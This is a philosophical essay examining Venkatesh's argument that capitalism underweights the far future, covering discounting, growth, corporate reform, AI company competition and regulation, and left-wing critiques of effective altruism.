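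Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are more optimistic about externalities. They defend markets under democratic government as the best system for the far future. They see externalities as failures of bargaining. If there were no transaction costs, people who breathe polluted air would strike a deal with the polluters. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to lower these costs, and to make harms easier to measure and tax. They add that most externalities are local, like the risk of a car crash.

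Extinction is an exception, because it would affect everyone, and people who don't exist yet can't bargain, however easy bargaining becomes. Goldstein and Salib accept that people in today's markets usually don't care about the distant future. They hope that much longer lives will help, since someone who expects to live for millennia has selfish reasons to protect it. That may be right, but people with ordinary lifespans are making the decisions about extinction now.

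### How steeply investors discount

Venkatesh's other argument would apply even if future people could reward investors. Investors value a benefit less the later it comes. The yearly rate at which they reduce its value, called the discount rate, is roughly the real interest rate, because that is what they could earn by lending their money. Long-term US government debt, one of the safest investments, has returned an average of 1.7% a year above inflation over 30 years. At that rate, an investor would rather have $20 today than $100 in a century or $400 million in a thousand years.

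A social planner who cared equally about people at all times would also discount a little, because society might end before a benefit arrived, a possibility Venkatesh calls catastrophic risk. In his 2007 report on climate change for the UK government, the economist Nicholas Stern put this risk at 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century. Venkatesh argues that investors must face a greater risk, because anything that ended society would end capital markets too, and a revolution could end capital markets without ending society. Managers have reasons to discount even more steeply. Their firm could fail while the market carried on, they may retire before a project pays off, and shareholders often want returns within a few years.

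This shows that investors should discount more than the planner, other things being equal, but not how much more. At the 1.7% interest rate, a benefit a thousand years away keeps about one part in 21 million of its weight. At Stern's 0.1%, it keeps about 37%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because Stern's applies to well-being and the interest rate applies to money.

An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If people keep getting richer, then, a dollar will matter less in the future, even to someone who cares equally about everyone. Economists often write the discount rate for money as

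r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate for well-being, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern set δ at 0.1% and η at 1, which means that doubling someone's consumption halves what another dollar is worth to them. The average rate in the *Stern Review* was about 1.4%, which implies growth of about 1.3% a year.

| Yearly rate | Applies to | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years |
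|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern's catastrophic risk) | well-being | 90% | 37% |
| 1.4% (Stern's average rate) | money | 25% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1.7% (US government debt) | money | 19% | 1 in 21 million |

So when both rates apply to money, the planner gives a benefit in a thousand years about 19 times the investor's weight, not 8 million times. Venkatesh says in a footnote that discounting is ultimately about utility, and asks readers to assume that there is no inflation and that money holds its value. But removing inflation from an interest rate leaves the part that reflects growth, which a longtermist can accept. Broome (1994) points out in *Discounting the future* that one can consistently discount future goods that people buy and sell while refusing to discount future well-being.

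Even the factor of 19 assumes that today's rates will last for a thousand years. The economist Tyler Cowen (2007) explains in *Caring about the Distant Future* why uncertainty about future rates favours lower ones. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% every year or 5% every year. A dollar in a hundred years is worth about 37 cents today at 1%, and less than one cent at 5%. The average is about 19 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%, lower than the 3% average of the two rates. Over longer periods, the effective rate falls towards 1%, because the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average value.

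Governments do not always use lower rates than investors, either. The UK Treasury's guidance for public projects used a rate of 3.5%, according to *Comparing Time Present with Time Future*, an article on Stern's approach to discounting. That is about twice the interest rate that worries Venkatesh. His planner follows longtermist advice, but a real government may not.

Growth is no reason to discount survival itself, because richer people benefit less from an extra dollar but no less from being alive. Cowen makes a similar point about a policy that would kill one person either today or in fifty years. The later death is at least as bad, because the person in fifty years will probably have a happier life. Valuing survival in money gives the same result. If willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income, the value of survival rises by 1.3% a year on Stern's assumptions, which cancels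 the discount for growth and leaves a discount rate of 0.1%. A planner deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction should therefore use a figure close to Venkatesh's 37%.

An investor's discount rate, however, makes little difference in that case. Discounting reduces the value of future payments, but the public-goods problem has already removed nearly all of the return, since nobody will pay Alphabet in a thousand years for having kept humanity alive. Discounting strengthens Venkatesh's argument more when a firm could sell the distant benefit, such as the results of slow research, but the gap is then much smaller than his figures suggest.

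Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of 10^14 future people. If the risk stayed at that level, Thorstad's formula would give only about 95 billion, so a longtermist who relies on the larger number has to expect catastrophic risk to fall far below 0.1% a year.

### The objection from economic growth

Cowen agrees that future generations cannot make contracts in today's markets, and that market interest rates are too high for many social purposes. He also insists that the end of the world would be terrible however far away it was. But he thinks that caring about the distant future strengthens the case for market economies.

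Cowen's reason is compound growth. If the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. Income per person takes 393 years to rise from $500 to $25,000 at 1% annual growth, but just over 80 years at 5%. Cowen therefore proposes making political choices that maximise sustainable economic growth, perhaps within limits set by human rights. He counts leisure and the environment as part of growth, and thinks market institutions are the best way to achieve it. The resulting gains could outweigh whatever markets lose through externalities and short-sighted investment.

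Venkatesh gives four answers.

1. Capitalism may not deserve the credit for modern growth. Scientific discoveries, fossil fuels, colonisation and even the potato arrived in the same period. Comparisons such as North and South Korea suggest that capitalism mattered, but other differences between the countries make its contribution hard to measure.
2. Even if capitalism has produced the most growth so far, another system might do better from now on. Marx thought that capitalism would develop production up to a point and then hold it back.
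3. Growth cannot compound forever. William MacAskill calculates that after 10,000 years of 2% growth, the economy would be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy.
4. Growth does not reliably increase welfare. It has brought factory farming and weapons of mass destruction as well as medicine, and some research finds that reported happiness in a country does not rise much as it gets richer.

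The first two answers give reasons for doubt but little support for an alternative. Venkatesh says nothing has falsified Marx's prediction, but the prediction has no date, so it is hard to see what could falsify it. Goldstein and Salib draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Marx expected capitalism to push wages down and concentrate power, but wages are now far higher than in his day and power is more widely spread. They credit these changes to markets and democratic government together, including the welfare state. Venkatesh also credits the welfare state with much of the gain in welfare, but points out that anticapitalists did a lot to create it.

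Cowen fairly replies that richer people may raise their standards for calling themselves "very happy", so reported happiness could stay level while actual happiness rises. Happiness surveys also miss one of the largest benefits of growth, which is that people who would otherwise have died are alive.

The limit on compounding matters more over the very long term. If growth eventually levels off, faster growth now mostly means reaching the same level sooner, whereas extinction is permanent. Cowen says that his principle doesn't need a horizon of millions of years, since after about 110 years one extra percentage point of growth makes a country three times as rich as it would otherwise have been. That makes growth very important for the next few centuries, but it doesn't show that growth matters as much as survival after that. Goldstein and Salib suggest that speed has one lasting benefit, because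 more of the universe moves out of our reach with every year of delay. This matters only if our descendants settle a great deal of space.

Growth could also raise or lower the risk of extinction. New technologies create dangers, but the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that faster growth could take us through the most dangerous period sooner. Venkatesh acknowledges that the evidence on this is thin.

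Cowen's objection is stronger against abandoning markets than against correcting them. Extinction would end growth, so anyone who wants sustainable growth has a reason to pay to prevent extinction. A society could leave most production to markets and still fund prevention publicly.

### Reforming capitalism instead

*Ethics of the Far Future* (2021), an article in the student journal *Inquiries*, responds to a version of Venkatesh's argument that he presented at a conference that year. It argues that longtermists need not become anticapitalists, because corporations could act as "immortal investors". A corporation can outlive all its owners, and shareholders cannot demand their capital back. So it could wait as long as a project needed and would have its own stake in the far future.

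Corporations still have to raise money from mortal investors, who may not want to wait for distant profits. The article suggests two ways around this problem. Shareholders who don't want to wait can sell to younger people who will, so today's share price can reflect those profits. And "universal investors", such as very large funds that own a little of everything, cannot escape damage to the whole economy by moving their money. The collapse of civilisation would cost them their entire portfolio, so they have a reason to press companies to avoid it.

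The series of ever younger shareholders has the same structure as Broome's chain of forest owners and could fail in the same ways. Legal immortality doesn't protect a corporation from bankruptcy or expropriation. In the 2025 paper, Venkatesh argues that even a firm that rationally pursued its own long-term interests would discount more than society should. An immortal corporation would also pursue its own future profits, which are not the same as future people's welfare.

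Universal investors are more promising, because a few huge funds could agree to share the cost of safety more easily than eight billion people could. But they would still be protecting their portfolios, which are worth far less than everyone's lives, and each fund would prefer the others to pay.

The article also argues that its reforms are at least as feasible as dismantling capitalism. This is plausible, and it counts against the strong claim much more than the weak one. Venkatesh himself mentions legal duties on firms to pursue long-term goals and incentives for investors to hold shares for longer as policies that might help.

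The weak claim may not be anticapitalist at all. In an online discussion of Venkatesh's paper in January 2025, Matthew Barnett objected to another reader's use of the term. He wrote that most economists think governments should tax or regulate markets when they fail, and that few of those economists would call themselves anticapitalists. He thought "well-regulated capitalism" would be a less misleading name. Goldstein and Salib could accept much of the weak claim under that name, since they want democratic governments to correct market failures.

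The label does follow from Venkatesh's definition. If an economy is more capitalistic the more its private owners decide what it produces, then a carbon tax makes it slightly less capitalistic, because the state is influencing production. Besides taxes and subsidies, he suggests that states could run their own programmes to reduce catastrophic risk, invest in projects that private investors find too slow, and take over especially dangerous industries. Many supporters of well-regulated capitalism would resist some of these measures.

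But his arguments support intervention only where markets neglect the long term. They give no reason to nationalise restaurants, for example, although doing so would make the economy less capitalistic. The government that intervenes must also look further ahead than the market does. Cowen doubts that governments usually do, since politicians often look no further than the next election.

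## Competition between AI companies and the case for another economic system

A company that cared only about profit would sell a profitable technology even if it made human extinction more likely. Venkatesh thinks a company with better motives would probably end up selling it too.

### A company that tries to hold back

Suppose that longtermists run Alphabet and decide not to release its dangerous technology. The shareholders want a return on their investment, but Alphabet makes no profit from the technology and struggles to raise more money because investors prefer companies with fewer scruples. It fires its chief executive. The new one is also a moral person who cares about the long term, but she can see that if Alphabet holds back, it will go on shrinking, she will lose her job, and a competitor will probably release something just as dangerous anyway. So she releases the technology.

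The threat of losing her job would not excuse her if refusing could save humanity. But refusing seems pointless, and that changes the moral question. Venkatesh calls this problem pre-emption in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023). His main example is Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons and knows that another chemist will take it if he doesn't. Utilitarians often defend voting by saying that one vote has a small chance of deciding an election. George can't justify refusing in that way, because somebody will do the work whatever he decides. A clothing manufacturer who wants to treat workers better is in a similar position if a harsher rival would take the business.

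Pre-emption is rarely complete, though. Venkatesh accepts this for carbon emissions, where cutting your own by a tonne probably reduces the world's, though by less than a tonne. An AI company that held back might likewise delay a dangerous technology by some months, or leave fewer companies running it. As Amia Srinivasan recounts in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), the effective altruist William MacAskill used to argue that the harm done by a lucrative career was morally irrelevant, since someone else would do the job anyway. His careers charity, 80,000 Hours, later backed away from this, partly because a person who goes into banking probably increases the number of bankers. The new chief executive may also be less replaceable than she thinks.

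Venkatesh believes that something like his example is already happening in AI, with many developers fearing what they are building but continuing because of competition. He cites a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The survey is evidence of fear, but it doesn't show that competition keeps those researchers working. Some may think the benefits are worth the risk, or that the work is safer with them involved.

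OpenAI is a better example. People who worried about existential risk, and about competitive races in particular, founded it as a nonprofit. Venkatesh writes that it has since moved to for-profit status to attract the capital it needs to stay at the front of the field. This simplifies slightly, because a nonprofit kept formal control of the for-profit company after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, but the need for capital did push OpenAI toward profit-making. He finds the same pattern at Citigroup, whose chief executive, Chuck Prince, stayed out of securities backed by American mortgages in the early 2000s while rivals made money from them. Under growing pressure, Prince expanded into them from 2005, shortly before the financial crisis.

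Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to protect itself from part of this. Under the share structure in its October 2026 filing to go public, a trust elects most of the board, and the co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trustees may not directly hold company stock. Public shareholders would find it very hard to remove a chief executive for being too careful. Investors could still refuse to buy the shares, and customers could switch to a competitor with a better model.

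### Why owners might block reform

Venkatesh's strong claim is that another economic system should replace capitalism as the predominant one. He begins his argument by doubting that governments will do enough to tax, regulate or take over companies while capitalists remain powerful.

Venkatesh's definition of capitalism doesn't guarantee that capitalists will be powerful. He allows that John Rawls's "property-owning democracy" might combine private ownership with a much more equal spread of power, in which case his argument supports either Rawls's system or a noncapitalist one. But capitalism has so far always produced class societies, and he expects owners to use their position. They tend to want less regulation and lower taxes than the average voter. His evidence for this is a study of the wealthiest Americans, many of whom are capitalists. Owners can withhold investment, influence opinion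 through the media they own, and pay for lobbying and election campaigns.

Governments have sometimes acted against capitalists' interests, for example by restricting child labour and regulating pollution, usually because trade unions, social movements or voters put pressure on them. Future people can't strike, demonstrate or vote, so Venkatesh concludes that they will tend to lose when their interests conflict with those of capitalists.

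This argument is more convincing for slow harms like climate change than for AI. If an AI system might kill everyone within a few decades, today's voters have as strong a reason to object as anyone.

Longtermists might reply that some capitalists care about the future and give a lot of money to protect it. Venkatesh answers that the two most prominent are Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. He thinks both put their business interests ahead of their ethics, and that owners as a group are too insulated from criticism to notice their mistakes. Two people are a small sample, and his Alphabet example is a better answer because it holds even if the owners are entirely ethical.

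### Democratic and public control

Venkatesh cites things that noncapitalist institutions already do fairly well, but he doesn't design an alternative system. States educate most children and fund research that is too slow for private investors, and volunteers write Wikipedia. Following the philosophers Andreas Schmidt and Daan Juijn, he compares a general capacity to provide public goods to a strong immune system, which helps against whatever disease comes along. He concedes in a footnote that the theoretical and historical case for capitalism is stronger for private goods.

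Venkatesh accepts that elected politicians might neglect the far future as managers do. He says the best argument for democratic control is that it leaves more room for altruism. Voters may be no less selfish than capitalists on average, but those who care about future people can vote accordingly, while a capitalist who acts on that concern may lose the company. He adds that this difference will grow if people become more altruistic over time, as many effective altruists expect.

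Voting for a good cause won't put anyone out of business, but a voter's altruism has to extend to strangers living thousands of years from now and hold up in a campaign where other voters want cheaper fuel. Venkatesh describes this part of his argument as more speculative and says he is therefore less confident of the strong claim.

Venkatesh is more specific about AI. He suggests that states could nationalise it or place it under some other noncapitalist control, along with arms, biotechnology and the nuclear sector. He doesn't say how a public AI developer would be run or who would oversee it. The suggestion fits the weak claim, because a country could take over its AI industry and leave capitalism predominant elsewhere. So even if the Alphabet example is entirely right, it supports public control of a few dangerous industries far more than it supports a new economic system.

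### What AI companies have asked for

Events in 2026 offer some evidence about whether owners resist regulation. In September, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI worse. Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which AI developers would compete on safety, but Amodei had decided that this was not enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

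Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed binding rules for the companies with the most advanced models. These companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

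Venkatesh's account of competition explains well why an AI company might support regulation. A company that would lose money and customers by slowing down alone may be happy to slow down if its rivals must do the same. Competition therefore gives a well-meaning owner a motive to ask for a law, which counts against Venkatesh's claim that owners resist regulation.

Self-interest could also explain Amodei's call for regulation, because a rule that holds every company back can protect the one in front. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", and Eva Terry (2026),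 in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

Some of this supports Venkatesh's argument. Other people with money in AI may resist a slowdown even if a few chief executives don't. Welcoming a slowdown in principle is also easy, and companies face a harder test when a bill that would reduce their profits is close to passing. But owners may not be the main obstacle. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

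Employees have also asked for limits. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Venkatesh could reasonably see this as the kind of altruism that would have more effect if workers had a say in production. But the workers and some of their bosses were asking for similar things, which would be surprising if the main conflict were between classes.

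### Rivalry between states

The employees wanted an international effort, which points to a difficulty for any national solution. Amodei writes that a decision not to build AI might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He is applying the new chief executive's reasoning to countries instead of companies.

Changing the economic system would not remove that kind of competition. The Soviet Union had a command economy and no shareholders, and it still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. It was afraid of falling behind the United States, and a socialist country with an AI programme could be just as afraid of falling behind another country, whether capitalist or socialist.

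Public control might still make the race easier to slow. A government can skip a generation of AI models without going bankrupt, and it can sign a treaty, which a company can't. It would also have fewer developers to watch on its own territory. But a state that owned its AI industry would be regulating itself, and its generals might want the most powerful models even more than investors do. The balance between these effects probably depends on how democratic the state is and how much it trusts its rivals. Venkatesh's argument is about competition in markets and doesn't settle the matter.

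### Effective altruism's critics on the left

Venkatesh begins *Capitalism and the Very Long Term* by quoting Srinivasan's remark that effective altruism "might for example turn out to support anti-capitalist revolution". She was reviewing a book by MacAskill and did not think this likely. In her view, effective altruists treat the symptoms of global inequality and ignore its causes, such as debt, imperialism and the exploitation of labour, so their movement "leaves everything just as it is".

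Srinivasan also doubts that effective altruists' methods could ever lead them to recommend a revolution. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He took the historical odds of such a student becoming an MP, one in thirty, multiplied them by an estimate of the resources an MP controls, and valued the attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan argues that nobody can do this calculation for a revolutionary, because it would mean putting a probability and a value on an unrecognisably different world.

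Alexander Dietz criticises effective altruism's emphasis on what individuals should do. The philosopher Alice Crary develops the complaint in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) with an example from animal charity. In 2019, Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates charities on effective altruist principles, recommended eight organisations that work on farmed animals. Six of them mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. Crary thinks that the evaluators favoured these groups because short-term improvements are easier to measure than political change, and that this may strengthen the industry.

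Many effective altruists accept part of this and say they should count the effects of social movements too. Crary replies that better measurement will not help. She argues that people recognise injustice from within particular circumstances and histories, which effective altruists can't do while they try to judge everything from a detached, universal point of view. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she extends the criticism to longtermist thinking about the far future. She says that MacAskill and his fellow longtermist Toby Ord consider only those remedies for climate change that fit the present economic system.

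Venkatesh shares the critics' main complaint, that effective altruists have mostly defended capitalism or kept quiet about it, but he disagrees with Crary about the cause. He uses the detached point of view that she rejects, adds up welfare across thousands of years, and argues against capitalism on that basis. This shows that the method doesn't have to favour existing institutions. He doesn't answer her claim that the method misses injustice, because he deliberately argues from efficiency and says little about justice. He also takes the danger from AI seriously, whereas Srinivasan suspected in 2015 that the idea appealed to people in Silicon Valley because it made their work seem so important.

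People can also want systemic change without being socialists. A reader of the online post *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection* noted that the economist Lant Pritchett makes a version of the objection that looks closer to neoliberalism.

### An appeal to effective altruists

In an earlier online post, Venkatesh made the case for socialism to effective altruists. He wrote that they already believe the world economy allocates resources badly, since otherwise nobody would need effective altruism. They also believe that concern for others can change how people behave, or effective altruism would be impossible. He concluded that they should be interested in economic systems that rely more on altruism and less on self-interest, and he called the movement for such a system socialism.

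Venkatesh conceded that some socialist experiments had an immense human cost, that he would rather have lived in West Germany than East Germany, and that it is hard to see how one person could change an economic system. But he thought socialism's record was mixed, citing healthcare in Cuba, human development in the Indian state of Kerala, economic growth in China and the Soviet contribution to eradicating smallpox. He wanted some effective altruists to fund research on alternative systems, learn from the history of socialism and work with socialist politicians, though he did not want them all to become socialists. He suggested that if effective altruists had read more socialist criticism of capitalism, they might have noticed sooner how dangerous it was to depend on billionaires and to let companies race to build AI.

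Socialists, in turn, are often hostile to effective altruism. Venkatesh attributes this partly to the movement's closeness to capitalists and partly to misunderstandings. He wrote *A Socialist Guide to Effective Altruism* to correct some of them.

Several readers thought his definition was too broad because it covers both a command economy and a market economy with generous redistribution. One argued that, on the looser meaning, effective altruists already do plenty, for example by helping governments remove lead from the environment. On the stricter meaning, the evidence is thin, and economists usually credit China's growth to its move away from socialism. Venkatesh replied that he meant a movement towards a more altruistic economy as much as a finished system. He acknowledged that the history is controversial and said his expertise lay in the theoretical case. It is reasonable for him to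 focus on the theory, but the theory would have little support if the historical evidence went against it.

Another reader mentioned that the US government spent about $6.1 trillion in 2023, very little of it on the causes effective altruists care about most. This is a problem for the idea that democratic control gives altruism more influence. But someone else pointed out that the fair comparison is with what taxpayers would have done with the money themselves, which is a much lower standard than the best charities.

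Readers also told him that effective altruism already has a large left wing. In a 2022 survey of the movement, about 37% of respondents placed themselves on the left and about 40% on the centre-left. Venkatesh said this was more than he had remembered, but added that people who vote for Bernie Sanders don't necessarily bring socialist ideas into their work as effective altruists.

His reply about tractability matters most for anyone deciding what to do. Large groups have changed economic systems before, he argued, so radical change looks much more feasible if we ask what a movement could do instead of what one person could. His paper *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?* (2021) gives an example in which questions about the group and the individual have different answers. Fred and Mary have a garden that needs weeding and, urgently, watering. It would be best if one watered while the other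 weeded, and disastrous if both watered. If each knows that the other will probably do nothing, each ought to water, even though together they ought to split the jobs.

The same reasoning can also support an objection to Venkatesh. Perhaps effective altruists, workers and voters together ought to replace capitalism, but a single donor has to take other people's behaviour as given. If most of them won't join, that donor may do more good by paying for mosquito nets or AI safety research. Venkatesh's more modest request, that a few effective altruists study other economic systems, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a mass movement.
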